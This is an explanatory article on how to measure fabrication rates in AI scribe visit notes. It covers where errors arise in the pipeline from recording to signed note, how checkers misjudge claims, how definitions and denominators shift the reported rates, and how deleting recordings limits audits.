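# Measuring how often AI-written visit notes contain fabrications when there is no perfect record of the visit

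## How an AI visit note is made, and why its errors are hard to count

An AI scribe is software that records or receives a clinical conversation and drafts a note from it. The clinician reads, edits and signs the draft. The signed note enters the patient's medical record, where it guides later care and, in the United States, determines what the clinic can bill.

AI scribes have spread quickly. Topaz, Peltonen and Zhang (2025) report in *Beyond human ears* that about 30% of physician practices use them. At one large health system they cite, physicians used scribes in more than 2.5 million visits or consultations within 14 months. In England, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* that 27 products were in use and that none was a regulated medical device. Healthwatch England, a patients' watchdog, had found scribes getting drug names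 and diagnoses wrong.

Some of these errors are fabrications. A claim is one checkable statement in a note, such as "denies chest pain". A fabrication is a claim with no support in the encounter or in the material the scribe received. Gefen (2026), in *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record*, describes a patient who agreed to AI transcription and later found a letter that wrongly said she had taken a drug. The opposite error is an omission, which is something established in the encounter that should be in the note but is missing.

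Fabrications are hard to count because the visit is over by the time anyone checks the note. The checker can only compare the note with a reference record, which may be a recording, a transcript, a script, a chart or a participant's memory, and each of these is incomplete in a different way.

### From sound to signed note

Kuhn (2026), in *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, describes a chain of stages that each work only from the previous stage's output, so no stage after the microphone has access to the visit itself.

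First, a microphone in a phone, tablet or laptop picks up voices and room noise, and the device digitizes the signal. The system doesn't capture a patient's gestures or anything the clinician sees or feels but doesn't say aloud. This stage mostly loses information, but later stages can fill the gaps with something wrong.

Speech recognition then turns the signal into a transcript by finding a probable sequence of words, based on the sound and patterns in earlier data. A wrong word can reverse the meaning. Topaz and colleagues describe an older dictation system that wrote "no vascular flow" when the clinician had said "normal vascular flow", which led to an unnecessary procedure. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* reports a Dutch-language draft that replaced the name of the heart drug nebivolol with a statement that the patient was having no fun.

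Speech recognisers can also produce text that matches no speech in the recording. Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Careless Whisper*, ran 13,140 short interview clips through OpenAI's Whisper in 2023. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken. These were more common for people who paused for longer. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites an experiment in which a later Whisper model produced text for 40.3% of inputs that contained no speech. Medical visits have plenty of silence, while a doctor examines or types, but scribe products may filter it out before transcription, so neither figure is an estimate of how often this happens in a clinic.

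Word accuracy is a poor guide to whether a note is right. In *Beyond WER*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2026) added background noise to 272 simulated consultations and ran the clean and noisy versions through the same speech recogniser and language model. Mild, steady noise raised the word error rate by only 0.71 percentage points but doubled the share of outputs rated unsafe, from 13.6% to 27.2%. The rater was another language model, which compared each output with facts that physicians had checked. A handful of words caused most of the harm. Three or four flights of stairs became three or four steps, two hours of pain became two days, and a patient's statement that "I don't see" a circular rash lost the "don't".

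The software also has to identify who is speaking. If it gets this wrong, the note can record a doctor's question as a patient's complaint, or a mother's illness as her daughter's, even if every word is transcribed correctly.

Next, a language model turns the transcript into a draft note. It receives the transcript and formatting instructions, then writes the note by repeatedly adding a likely next piece of text. This step can introduce claims that have no source. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and found physical examination findings in notes of telephone calls. They also found the products filling in inaudible speech with specifics. In a chest-pain consultation, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible and the note listed an aspirin allergy, which could lead a later clinician to withhold a drug the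 patient needs. When another patient's name was inaudible, the note gave it as "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy. The researchers did not count how often the products marked such gaps as unknown instead.

Other drafting errors misreport something that was said. In one of the same consultations, a clinician proposed a thumb splint and immediately changed it to a wrist brace, but notes from two products recorded that the splint had been applied. Drafting can also remove transcript errors. Kuhn cites a test of five products on simulated visits in which only 19.5% of transcript errors reached the note.

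In the last stage, the clinician edits the note. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026), a study at the University of California, Davis, found that physicians changed a median of 9% of the words and left 14.9% of notes untouched. In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, emergency doctors added a median of 50 words per note and deleted a median of zero. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examined 713 edits and found that most concerned clinical content. Tests, procedures or orders were involved in 40% of the edits, and symptoms in 30%. Some edits removed symptoms that nothing in the encounter supported.

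Clinicians' edits to a draft are a weak proxy for its errors. A clinician may leave a draft unchanged because it has no errors or because they did not read it. Words they add may repair an omission, report an examination the microphone could not pick up, or introduce a new mistake. The fabrication rate in draft notes is a different quantity from the rate in signed notes, and a study has to state which it measures.

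### Supported is not the same as true

It is easy to confuse what happened in a visit, what people said, what the reference record contains, and what the note contains. These differ in ordinary practice, and did so before AI scribes arrived.

*Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians' Observed Behavior* (Berdahl, Moran and colleagues, 2019) compared physicians' notes with what they were seen and heard doing. Observers shadowed nine emergency medicine residents through 180 encounters between 2016 and 2018. Where the notes described examining a body system in a way that could be checked, observers confirmed the examination 53.2% of the time. For the review of symptoms, in which a doctor asks about each body system in turn, audio confirmed 38.5% of the systems in the notes. That figure treats the stock phrase "all other systems negative" as a claim to have covered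 all 14 systems. Without the phrase, it rises to 54.2%.

*Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation* (Weiner, Flanagan and colleagues, 2024) compared clinicians' own notes with transcripts of 49 recorded visits. Nearly half the notes contained information or observations absent from the transcript. Weiner and colleagues suspect the cause is templates that insert ready-made text. Some of the unmatched observations may still have been correct, since a transcript cannot show what a doctor saw.

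What people say during a visit can also be wrong. For *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* (2026), Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues scripted 20 interpreter mistakes into simulated Spanish and English visits and ran the audio through two AI scribes. One scribe repeated 11 of the mistakes in its notes and the other repeated 12. In one case the patient said in Spanish that he sometimes felt hot, the interpreter said "sweat", and both notes listed sweating.

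The reference record can therefore support a false claim or fail to support a true one. The table gives an example of each combination of support and truth, with a transcript as the reference record.

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **Supported by the transcript** | The patient reports two hours of pain. The transcript and the note both have "two hours". | The patient feels hot, the interpreter says "sweat", and the note lists sweating. |
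| **Not supported by the transcript** | The doctor listens to the chest in silence, finds nothing wrong, and types "lungs clear" into the note. | The consultation is by telephone, and the note contains physical examination findings. |

A checker is any person, panel or model that labels claims or notes as fabricated or not. A checker with only a transcript can tell the rows of this table apart but not the columns. It will tend to flag "lungs clear" if the clinician examined the lungs silently, even though the finding is not a fabrication. It will pass "two days of pain" if the speech recogniser transcribed "two hours" as "two days", even though nothing in the encounter supports the claim. An audio recording would reveal the transcription error but not the silent examination.

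The claim in the sweating example is false, but somebody in the room did say it, so under the definition used here it is an error but not a fabrication. The same applies when a patient misremembers a dose. Summaries of interviews and meetings can also repeat false statements that somebody made, and *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2026) lists both among the settings where speech recognition is now used.

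### Putting numbers on a checker

Checkers make mistakes, so the share of claims they flag can differ from the share that is fabricated. Four quantities describe this difference, and one hypothetical example illustrates all four.

Suppose a set of notes contains 1,000 claims, of which 50 are fabrications. The true rate is 50 out of 1,000, or 5%. A checker goes through the set and flags 40 of the 50. Its sensitivity, the share of real fabrications that it flags, is 80%. Of the 950 sound claims, it leaves 912 alone and wrongly flags 38. Its specificity, the share of sound claims that it leaves unflagged, is 912 out of 950, or 96%. Altogether it has flagged 40 + 38 = 78 claims, so the flagged rate is 7.8%. In symbols:

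flagged rate = (sensitivity × true rate) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

0.078 = (0.80 × 0.05) + (0.04 × 0.95)

This checker overstates the fabrication rate by more than half, even though its accuracy looks respectable. Nearly half of its flags are false alarms because sound claims vastly outnumber fabricated ones, so even a small error rate among sound claims produces many flags. In a set of notes with no fabrications, it would be expected to flag about 4% of the claims. A checker can also understate the rate. One with perfect specificity and 80% sensitivity would report 4% when the true rate is 5%.

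The example also assumes that somebody knows which 50 claims are fabrications. Sensitivity and specificity can't be calculated without knowing this, and in real studies nobody knows for certain because there is no complete record of the visit.

Researchers often fall back on asking whether two checkers agree. Raw agreement flatters them when fabrications are rare, because two people who flag almost nothing will agree on almost everything. Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement expected by chance. Say two checkers label the same 100 claims. Both flag 6, both leave 86 alone, and each flags 4 that the other does not, so they agree on 92%. Each flags 10% of the claims overall. Two checkers flagging 10% at random would both flag 1 claim in 100 and both pass 81, for a chance agreement of 82%. Kappa is the agreement achieved beyond chance, divided by the most that was available:

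kappa = (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.56

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The kappa in the example is similar to the average of 0.568 that Guo and colleagues obtained when eight coders sorted clinicians' edits to actual notes into types. They describe that value as moderate.

Two checkers can agree perfectly and both be wrong. For example, if they both work from a transcript that has "two days" where the speaker said "two hours", they can both pass a note that repeats the error.

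### Three published rates

Three studies of notes that AI drafted from clinical conversations reported figures that differ by up to a factor of about 21. Asgari and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, found hallucinations in 1.47% of note sentences. In the study by Taylor and colleagues, physicians judging drafts from their own visits reported content that was inaccurate, undiscussed and made up by the AI in 11.5% of drafts. Fox and colleagues found at least one verified failure, a category that includes omissions, in 31.3% of notes.

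## Deciding what counts as a fabrication and what to divide by

Part of the gap between the rates of 1.47%, 11.5% and 31.3% comes from choices that researchers make before anyone checks a note. They decide how to split the note into units, which kinds of error count, how far a note may go beyond what people said, and whether harmless errors matter. They also choose a denominator, which can change the rate more than twentyfold even when the labels stay the same.

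### Splitting a note into claims

A sentence is the easiest unit to count, but one sentence can hold several claims. "Reports two days of chest pain, denies fever, takes lisinopril" has at least three, and if only one is wrong, no single label describes the whole sentence well. The alternative is to split the text into individual claims, which researchers usually do with a language model.

*VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) evaluated the same texts by sentence and by claim. For each of 100 patients, it used two summaries of the hospital stay, one written by a clinician and one by a language model. Three clinicians checked every sentence and every claim against the patient's record. The median AI-written summary contained 8 sentences, or 28 claims. In a summary of that size, a single false claim puts an error in 12.5% of the sentences but is only 3.6% of the claims.

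Clinicians agreed more often about claims than about sentences (88.5% versus 84.7% for the AI-written text, and 73.3% versus 66.6% for the clinicians' text). When the clinicians' text was split into sentences, nearly a fifth of the units were fragments, instructions, questions or vague statements, which nobody can label true or false. Splitting it into claims reduced that share to 0.4%.

Splitting can introduce its own errors. One AI-written summary in the same study listed several tests and then several conditions that they had ruled out. The splitting model paired tests with conditions and produced the claim that a heart ultrasound had shown no infection around the eyes, which a heart ultrasound cannot show. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) compared several splitting methods on the same biographies and found that the number of claims and the accuracy score varied with the method,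 so a rate per claim is hard to interpret without knowing how the text was split. The paper recommends discarding any extracted claim that the original sentence does not support, so that the splitter's mistakes don't count against the writer.

### Contradictions, wrong details and misplaced text

An AI-written note can invent something that never came up in the visit or misstate something that did. Draper, Cox and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, counted these errors separately when they ran eight simulated consultations through seven products. They called it a hallucination if the note recorded "no chest pain" when nobody had mentioned chest pain, and a factual inaccuracy if the note said the patient had been ill for a week when it had been a year. Hallucinations made up 7.8% of all errors and factual inaccuracies 8.3%, so counting both as fabrications gives roughly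 twice as many as counting hallucinations alone.

Under the definition used here, both are fabrications, because nothing in the encounter supports "a week" either. The line is harder to draw in practice than on paper. Chung and colleagues gave their clinicians one label for statements that the record contradicted or only partly supported, and another for statements it did not mention. Where at least one of three clinicians had chosen the label for contradicted or partly supported statements, pairs of clinicians agreed only about a third of the time. (Selecting cases with at least one such vote lowers the figure by itself, but agreement was much better on supported statements selected in the same way.)

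Taylor and colleagues made a similar distinction in their survey of physicians. Their 11.5% excludes "accidental inclusions", meaning real information from the visit that the software wrongly included or attributed to the wrong person, such as recording a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's. These affected 9.3% of drafts. A definition that covered both would give a rate between 11.5% and 20.8%, depending on how many drafts had both problems.

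Text under the wrong heading is usually not a fabrication, because the claim still has support. The exception is when the heading changes the claim, as when a temperature the patient took at home appears among the clinic's own measurements. Judgments about misplaced text depend heavily on the reviewer's instructions. When Fox and colleagues replaced a strict review instruction with a lenient one, the share of these candidate errors that a model upheld rose from 4.3% to 88.5%.

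In the largest of these labelling exercises, Asgari and colleagues used a broad definition of fabrication that covered every note sentence the transcript did not support. They recruited 50 doctors to check 12,999 sentences from 450 notes, most of them based on mock primary care consultations. The notes came from 18 experiments of 25 notes each, nearly all of which tested a different way of getting GPT-4 to write the note. Two doctors read each note and marked unsupported sentences, as well as clinically relevant transcript sentences missing from the note. A senior clinician settled disagreements.

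The doctors found hallucinations in 1.47% of note sentences (191) and counted 3.45% of transcript sentences (1,712 of 49,590) as omissions. Because the percentages have different denominators, omissions look a little more than twice as common as hallucinations, although there were about nine times as many.

The hallucinations fell into four types:

| Type | What the note does | Sentences | Share |
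|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Gives information with no evidence in the transcript | 82 | 43% |
| Negation | Reverses a clinically relevant fact | 56 | 30% |
| Contextual | Mixes topics that are otherwise unrelated | 33 | 17% |
| Causality | Gives a cause that nobody stated | 20 | 10% |

A researcher who counted only the type labelled "fabrication" would report 0.63% from the same data. The types may not carry over well to other settings. *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation* applied them to discharge summaries at a Japanese hospital and found 12 contextual errors, 6 fabrications, 1 error of causality and no negations. With only 19 errors, it is hard to tell whether the documents differed or the reviewers distinguished the types differently.

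The 1.47% is also an average over very different conditions, so it doesn't describe any one scribe. In one experiment, GPT-4 extracted a list of facts before writing, and its 25 notes contained 54 hallucinations, compared with 3 in the 25 notes from one of the best configurations. Another experiment used notes written by clinicians, which had slightly more hallucinations and fewer omissions than the AI's. A third started with a deliberately bad note to test how well a second pass could repair it.

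All the authors worked for Tortus, a company that sells an AI scribe, and they developed the framework, called CREOLA, partly to improve its prompts. Tortus's own account of the work, *CREOLA*, dates the model to early 2024 and suggests that later models probably make fewer errors.

### How much a note may infer

When doctors write notes, they reword what patients say and add their own inferences. Pain "after I eat" becomes "postprandial pain". If a patient has burning stomach pain and takes ibuprofen every day, the doctor may write "likely peptic ulcer disease", even without having said so aloud. The most contested of these choices is whether to count that kind of inference as a fabrication when software makes it.

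Published instructions to checkers differ on how far a statement may go beyond the source. *AgenticSum* (2026) prompted a language model to reject any statement that required inference, clinical reasoning or medical knowledge. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), which evaluated an AI dental hygiene coach, prompted the checker to accept reasonable recommendations, including ones like "consider referral if...", even when the case description did not mention them. *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries* (2024) fell in between. Its annotators could check facts about the patient only against the hospital-course text, but they accepted general advice such as taking medications as prescribed.

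Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Literal Summarization*, measured how much this choice matters. They work for Augnito, another vendor. Their scheme has five tiers, one of them in two parts:

| Tier | What the note does | Example | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Repeats a statement | "I have a headache" becomes "headache" | Supported |
| 2a | Rewords it | "Pain after every meal" becomes "postprandial pain" | Supported |
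| 2b | Swaps a brand name for a generic one | Glucophage becomes metformin | Supported |
| 3 | Draws a clinical inference | Burning upper-abdominal pain and antacid use become "likely" peptic ulcer disease | Supported |
| 4 | Speculates without a basis | The patient reports no family history, and the note has a family history of diabetes | Hallucinated |
| 5 | Contradicts a statement | The patient denies drinking, and the note has an alcohol-related problem | Hallucinated |

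(The example for tier 4 is itself a contradiction, so even the scheme's own illustrations do not separate cleanly.)

Vachhani and colleagues had a language model write notes from 100 anonymised transcripts in several specialties. A language-model checker that required every claim to be stated directly in the transcript flagged a mean of 35.2%. A checker that could accept rewording and reasonable inference flagged 9.1%, and human annotators flagged 10.4%. The researchers conclude that the higher rate mostly reflects the strictness of the literal rule, and that the claims still flagged under the looser rule reflect genuine safety concerns.

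They are right that the literal rule works badly for medical notes. It flagged "lisinopril" because the patient had called the drug Zestril, and nobody would call that a fabrication. They also worry, reasonably, that a developer who tunes a scribe to pass a literal check may end up with notes that leave out the doctor's assessment. But their results don't show that clinical inference should count as support.

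The 26-point drop combines several causes. Besides a new rule, the second checker had a knowledge base of medical terms, diagnoses and drug names. It could look for support in any section of the note's fact list, and it followed a five-step procedure that labeled a claim "hallucinated" only as a last resort. For one sample visit, the paper lists ten claims on which the two checkers disagreed. Five of them concern vocabulary, such as "retrosternal" for pain that goes up into the chest. A literal checker with a good medical dictionary might have passed those five without being allowed to infer anything. The paper doesn't report how much of the overall drop came from vocabulary and how much from inference.

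The agreement with human annotators is weaker evidence than it looks. Two averages can be close even if the people and the model flagged different claims. The paper also does not report the number of annotators, their instructions or how well they agreed with one another. And if the annotators routinely accepted clinical inference, as the paper reports clinicians do, their agreement with a checker that had the same rule shows only that the checker applied it. Whether the rule is correct would still need to be tested.

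The sample note gives some reason for doubt. It describes the patient as 54 years old, but the transcript contains no age. It gives a smoking history of "15 pack-year" (the equivalent of a pack a day for 15 years), but the patient said only that he smoked for about 15 years. The second checker accepted "alert, in no acute distress" under a rule that allows the phrase when vital signs are normal, but the transcript contains no vital signs. It also accepted a plan to consider a referral to a gastroenterologist if symptoms persisted, though the doctor had not mentioned a referral. To show that both checkers catch real fabrications, the paper uses a family history of colorectal cancer and an allergy to sulfonamides, but neither appears in the printed note.

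A plausible inference can still do harm. *From Attribution to Abstention* (2026) describes a patient with a cough whom the doctor diagnosed with diabetes insipidus, a disorder that causes frequent urination. The AI-written summary added that the cough was probably a secondary symptom. Nobody in the conversation had linked the two, and a later clinician who believed the summary might not investigate the cough. In a consultation about prostate symptoms in Draper and colleagues' study, four of the seven products suggested a diagnosis that the clinician had not proposed, typically benign enlargement of the prostate. The diagnosis may well have been right, but a reader of the note would assume that the doctor had made it.

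Checkers could ask whether the doctor's words or actions show that the doctor drew an inference, rather than whether a competent doctor could have drawn it. In Augnito's sample visit, the doctor ordered a test for a bacterium and explained that it can cause ulcers. That supports "possible peptic ulcer", but the note's assessment reads "peptic ulcer disease", and nothing in the visit supports that certainty. Checkers will still disagree about some cases, so it is safest to label inferences separately and report the fabrication rate with and without them.

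### Whether only harmful errors count

An invented remark about a patient's computer skills and an invented diabetes diagnosis are both fabrications, but a hospital choosing a scribe cares far more about the second. Many studies therefore grade errors by their possible harm. The reported fabrication rate then also depends on how errors are graded.

Asgari and colleagues called an error major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or management when left uncorrected. By that standard, 84 of the 191 hallucinations (44%) were major, or 0.65% of note sentences, compared with 16.7% of omissions. They then graded the major errors by likelihood, based on how often the error occurred in a set of 25 notes, and by consequence, from minor harm up to the death or permanent incapacity of more than one patient. These grades assume that the clinician signs the note without correcting it, so they describe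 the harm an error could cause, not how often patients are harmed.

Taylor and colleagues had physicians rate each error from 0 to 5. Hallucinations appeared in 11.5% of drafts, but only 2.5% of drafts had one rated 4 or 5. The 11.5% may leave out fabrications that physicians considered harmless, because the paper's table of results combines a rating of 0 with "no concerns". The paper's examples of errors rated 0 include advice about substance abuse that the clinician never gave.

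Draper and colleagues averaged four doctors' ratings of each error's severity on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 4 or more for 18.8% of hallucinations and 5.3% of omissions. They then combined severity and frequency into a single score in two ways. In the linear version, an error's weight is its rating. In the exponential version, an error rated *w* has a weight of e^*w* − e, so a fatal error rated 5 counts for 146 and a moderate error rated 3 counts for 17.4. A fatal error therefore counts for less than two moderate ones in the linear version and more than eight in the exponential version. No measurement can settle which version is right, because that depends on how many small errors someone would accept to avoid a large one.

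Harm also depends on whether anyone is likely to notice the error. *Evaluating Patient Safety Risks in Generative AI* (Bednarczyk, Zaghir and colleagues, 2026) rated 14 kinds of failure on how often they occur, how severe they are and how easily a reader could detect them. Reviewers who tried the method on 36 AI-written discharge summaries agreed well on severity and detectability, but the summaries came from only four patients.

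The definition of a fabrication should not depend on severity. To judge severity, a checker has to guess what later clinicians will do with the note, and the same invented "no chest pain" could be harmless in one patient's record and dangerous in another's. If checkers label every fabrication first and grade its severity afterwards, the minor ones aren't lost and readers can apply their own threshold. There is still a sound case for publishing a rate for serious errors, since a buyer can learn little about safety from a total full of trivial ones.

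### From sentences to notes

Suppose a share *p* of sentences contain a hallucination, and a note has *n* sentences. If errors fall independently, the chance that every sentence is sound is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The rest of the notes have at least one error:

share of notes affected = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With Asgari and colleagues' rate and a note of 25 sentences, this gives:

1 − 0.9853^25 = 0.31

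So a rate of 1.47% per sentence can equal a rate of about 31% per note. The notes in the study that reported 1.47% were slightly longer, averaging about 29 sentences, which raises the per-note rate to 35%. These figures are close to Fox and colleagues' 31.3% by coincidence, since only 29.3% of the findings in Fox and colleagues' study were additions to the note.

Errors are not independent, however. A scribe that invents a physical examination for a telephone call will often invent several findings at once, and a name it gets wrong at the top of a note may recur throughout. Some visits are also harder than others. In Draper and colleagues' study, the median number of errors was 5 for a consultation about a rash and 0 for one about headaches. For a given total number of errors, clustering lowers the share of notes affected because more of the errors fall in the same notes.

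The experiment with 54 hallucinations shows how much clustering can lower the estimated share of notes that contain a hallucination. It supplied 25 of Asgari and colleagues' 450 notes but 28% of the hallucinations. If its notes were of average length, applying the formula separately to that experiment and to the other 17 implies that about 89% of its notes and about 28% of the others contain a hallucination. The combined estimate is 31% of all notes, down from 35%. This accounts only for clustering between experiments. Hallucinations probably also clustered within each experiment, which would lower the share further.

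Without a count for each note, the share of the 450 notes affected could be anywhere from less than 2% to 42%. The minimum is about seven notes, if the 191 sentences filled whole notes, and the maximum is 191, if each sentence was in a different note.

Fox and colleagues published counts for each note and found a mean of 1.09 verified failures per note. If failures were scattered at random, about 66% of notes would have at least one, but only 31.3% did, and the median note had none. Much of that difference comes from double counting, because several of their searches could find the same mistake. By one grouping, the 618 findings came from about 265 distinct errors, or 0.47 per note, which would affect about 37% of notes if scattered at random. Another grouping gave between 352 and 529 distinct errors, which would imply more clustering. The share of notes affected is the same under either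 grouping, because each note counts once however many findings it has.

Converting in the other direction, from drafts to sentences, can reverse a comparison. Taylor and colleagues' rate was 11.5% of drafts, and Asgari and colleagues' was 1.47% of sentences. If Taylor and colleagues' drafts had 25 sentences each and the errors were independent, their rate would be about 0.5% of sentences, a third of Asgari and colleagues' rate. The raw percentages therefore can't be ranked. The conversion doesn't show that the California drafts were better, because neither assumption is safe and the two groups used different definitions and checkers.

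Other denominators cause similar trouble:

- **Per element.** Some researchers divide by the parts that a note should contain, such as an allergy list or a medication list. Three invented drugs in one list may then count as one error.
- **Per case.** Fox and colleagues had about four notes for each consultation, because they tested three products and used two templates for one of them. A consultation with an error in any of its notes would count as affected, so a rate per consultation could be much higher than the rate per note.
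- **Per clinician.** In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, 47% of the staff who answered a survey had seen hallucinations during a trial. If 1% of notes contained one, a clinician who used the scribe for 60 visits would have a 45% chance of encountering at least one.
- **Per error.** Draper and colleagues' 7.8% is the share of errors that were hallucinations. It would rise if a product stopped omitting things and changed nothing else.

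Even studies that all report fabrications per claim can average them differently. Suppose a short note has 2 fabrications among 10 claims and a long one has 2 among 40. Averaging the two notes' rates gives 12.5%, but pooling all the claims gives 8%. Vachhani and colleagues report a mean rate across samples, while Asgari and colleagues pooled all their sentences. A table with the number of claims and fabrications in each note would let readers calculate either figure, as well as the share of notes that contain a fabrication.

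## Choosing what to check the note against

Once researchers have defined fabrication and chosen a denominator, they need to choose a reference record. Every record is incomplete, so a checker will miss some fabrications that the record doesn't reveal and flag some sound claims because the record lacks the evidence for them. The table gives examples of both kinds of error.

| Reference record | Fabrications it can expose | Fabrications it cannot expose | Sound claims a checker would wrongly flag |
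|---|---|---|---|
| Video with sound | Statements nobody made, examinations nobody performed | Invented results of an examination that did take place | Anything off camera, or before or after filming |
| Audio | Statements nobody made, words the software misheard | Invented findings from a silent examination | Real findings from a silent examination, answers given by nodding |
| Machine transcript | Content the language model added | Mistakes already in the transcript | Everything audio lacks, plus words the speech recogniser dropped |
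| Scripted visit with planted facts | Anything that contradicts or adds to the script | Kinds of fabrication that arise only in situations nobody scripted | True details that the actors improvised |
| Existing chart | False history, such as a drug the patient never took | Invented statements about today that fit the history | New symptoms, corrections of old errors |
| Doctor's own note of the visit | Claims that contradict what the doctor wrote | Claims that the doctor's template also inserted | True statements the doctor left out |
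| Clinician's memory | Plans and examinations the doctor knows did not happen | Plausible details the doctor cannot rule out | True details the doctor has forgotten |

### What recordings leave out

Audio is the obvious choice because scribes already record it, and it settles most disputes about who said what. But it doesn't capture what people see or do in silence.

*Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* (Menz, Scarfo and colleagues, 2026) compares an AI model's accuracy when given video and when given only sound. Ten pharmacists used smart glasses to film 110 mock interviews about a patient's medicines, with the packages at hand. The researchers used 10 of the films to refine their instructions to a Gemini model, then had it fill in 2,160 items of information from the other 100. It got 98% right from the video and 81% from the sound alone, with 10 omissions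 from the video and 358 from the sound. For the strength and form of each medicine, accuracy fell from 97% to 28% without the video. For the reason the patient was taking it, which people say aloud, accuracy was 99% either way.

The experiment compared inputs to a scribe, but a human checker with the same sound files would face much the same gap. If a note correctly gave a tablet's strength but nobody had read the label aloud, the checker would find no support for it. The gap is probably smaller in ordinary visits, where patients often don't bring their medicine packages. The researchers had also tuned their instructions on video rather than sound.

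Audio can also mislead a checker who understands only part of it. In the interpreter experiment by Rabotin and colleagues, 55% of the planted mistakes reached one scribe's notes and 60% reached the other's. Mistakes in interpreting the patient's words reached the notes far more often (80% and 100%) than mistakes in interpreting the clinician's (30% and 20%). A checker who speaks only English hears the patient through the interpreter, so a note that repeats the interpreter's mistake looks correct.

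In one scenario, the clinician asked in English about black stools or bright-red blood. The interpreter asked only about the blood, and the patient said no. Both notes recorded that the patient had denied black stools, which can be a sign of internal bleeding. A checker who spoke only English would find a question and an answer and pass the claim, but a bilingual checker would notice that the interpreter had never asked the patient about black stools. Rabotin and colleagues counted such denials as interpreter errors that the scribe had carried over, although they acknowledge that others could call some of them hallucinations. Excluding these denials lowers the two rates to 45% and 55%.

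The opposite mistake is possible too. One scribe recorded a child's wheezing, which had come up in Spanish but which the interpreter had left out. A checker who understood only English would flag this as a fabrication, even though it was true. The percentages are rough because there were only 20 planted mistakes, but the examples show that a checker needs to understand every language on the recording.

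A machine transcript has all the gaps of the audio, plus misheard words and wrongly identified speakers. Kuhn warns that these errors can persist even when a clinician speaks clearly and places the microphone well. Checking notes against the scribe's own transcript helps a developer compare prompts, but it misses every fabrication that began as a mishearing.

Checking the note against the transcript can also distort comparisons between groups of patients. *Your doctor is using AI to take notes. What could go wrong?* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in the Oman Observer, describes a small 2024 study in which all four transcription programs were less accurate for Black patients than for white patients. Mishearings that appear in both the transcript and the note are not counted, so the count misses the most errors for the patients whom the software mishears most.

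Video fills some of these gaps, depending on where the camera points. *Are there valid proxy measures of clinical behaviour?* (Hrisos, Eccles and colleagues, 2009) reviewed 15 reports that compared indirect evidence of what clinicians did with direct observation or recording. Only one, from 1986, had tested whether its direct method could detect the behaviour of interest. In that study, video captured a median of 48% of the content of a consultation, ranging from 10% to 100% depending on the clinical action. Modern cameras presumably do better, but no camera can record what a doctor feels by touch or hears through a stethoscope.

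Researchers can also lose the advantage of video by reducing it to a transcript of speech. For *Lost in transcription*, Treloar, Ting and colleagues (2025) filmed 135 surgical ward rounds at two Australian hospitals, transcribed what was said and compared the transcripts with the junior doctors' notes. Of 1,230 important points in the discussions, the notes omitted 28.3% and got 4.1% wrong. One patient said "I still feel nauseous" and the note read "Denies nausea or vomiting". But the comparison left out anything that was visible on film and not spoken. It also started from the discussion and looked for each point in the note. That method finds omissions and contradictions, but it would miss an invented claim on a subject that nobody had discussed. To find such claims, a checker has to start from the note and look for each claim in the record.

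### How long recordings last

Many audits cannot use recordings because they have been deleted. IPCSG's *Digital Exhaust or Digital Gold?* (2025), a patient group's summary of an article by Goodman and Morgan in the New England Journal of Medicine, reports that most and perhaps all US institutions delete transcripts once the note is final. They mainly worry that a verbatim transcript could become evidence in a malpractice suit. Many institutions never receive the audio from the scribe's vendor. The estimate of how many delete transcripts is informal, based on conversations among colleagues and in professional networks, because hospitals have not been publishing their policies.

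Disclosed retention periods range from no time at all to years. UCSF Health tells patients that it deletes all recordings within 30 days and does not use them for research. According to the Oman Observer article, UCLA Health keeps audio and transcripts for 14 days, and Microsoft stores them for up to 90 days for users of its Dragon Copilot scribe. Heidi lets customers choose to keep transcripts for 1 to 90 days, according to its *What is Data Storage in Healthcare?* Jane's *AI Scribe*, a guide for clinics that use Jane's software, lists options that include deleting recordings as soon as the software has produced a draft and keeping them indefinitely. Commure's *Data retention policy* gives a period of six years for audio, transcripts and notes.

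NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* allows organisations to delete the recording and transcript after a clinician signs off the summary, unless they need them to monitor the tool's safety and accuracy. That exception would cover an audit. However, a clinic that used the guidance's suggested wording for patients would be promising to delete the recording once the clinician has checked the notes. Keeping recordings for an audit would break that promise.

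If a vendor deletes recordings after 30 days and researchers choose notes at the end of a three-month trial, they can check only about the last third of the notes against the original audio. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* (Harvey, Morita and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-month trial in Hawaii with a 30-day limit. Clinicians generated more than 25,600 notes, and the evidence on accuracy consists of their own ratings of 494 of them. They gave 86.6% of those notes one of the top two scores on a five-point scale, but nobody can now check these ratings against the recordings.

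Deleting the recording also prevents anyone from tracing the source of an error that surfaces late. A patient who finds an unfamiliar diagnosis in her record six months after a visit can show that it is wrong, but usually not whether the scribe invented it, the speech recogniser misheard it or the doctor said it.

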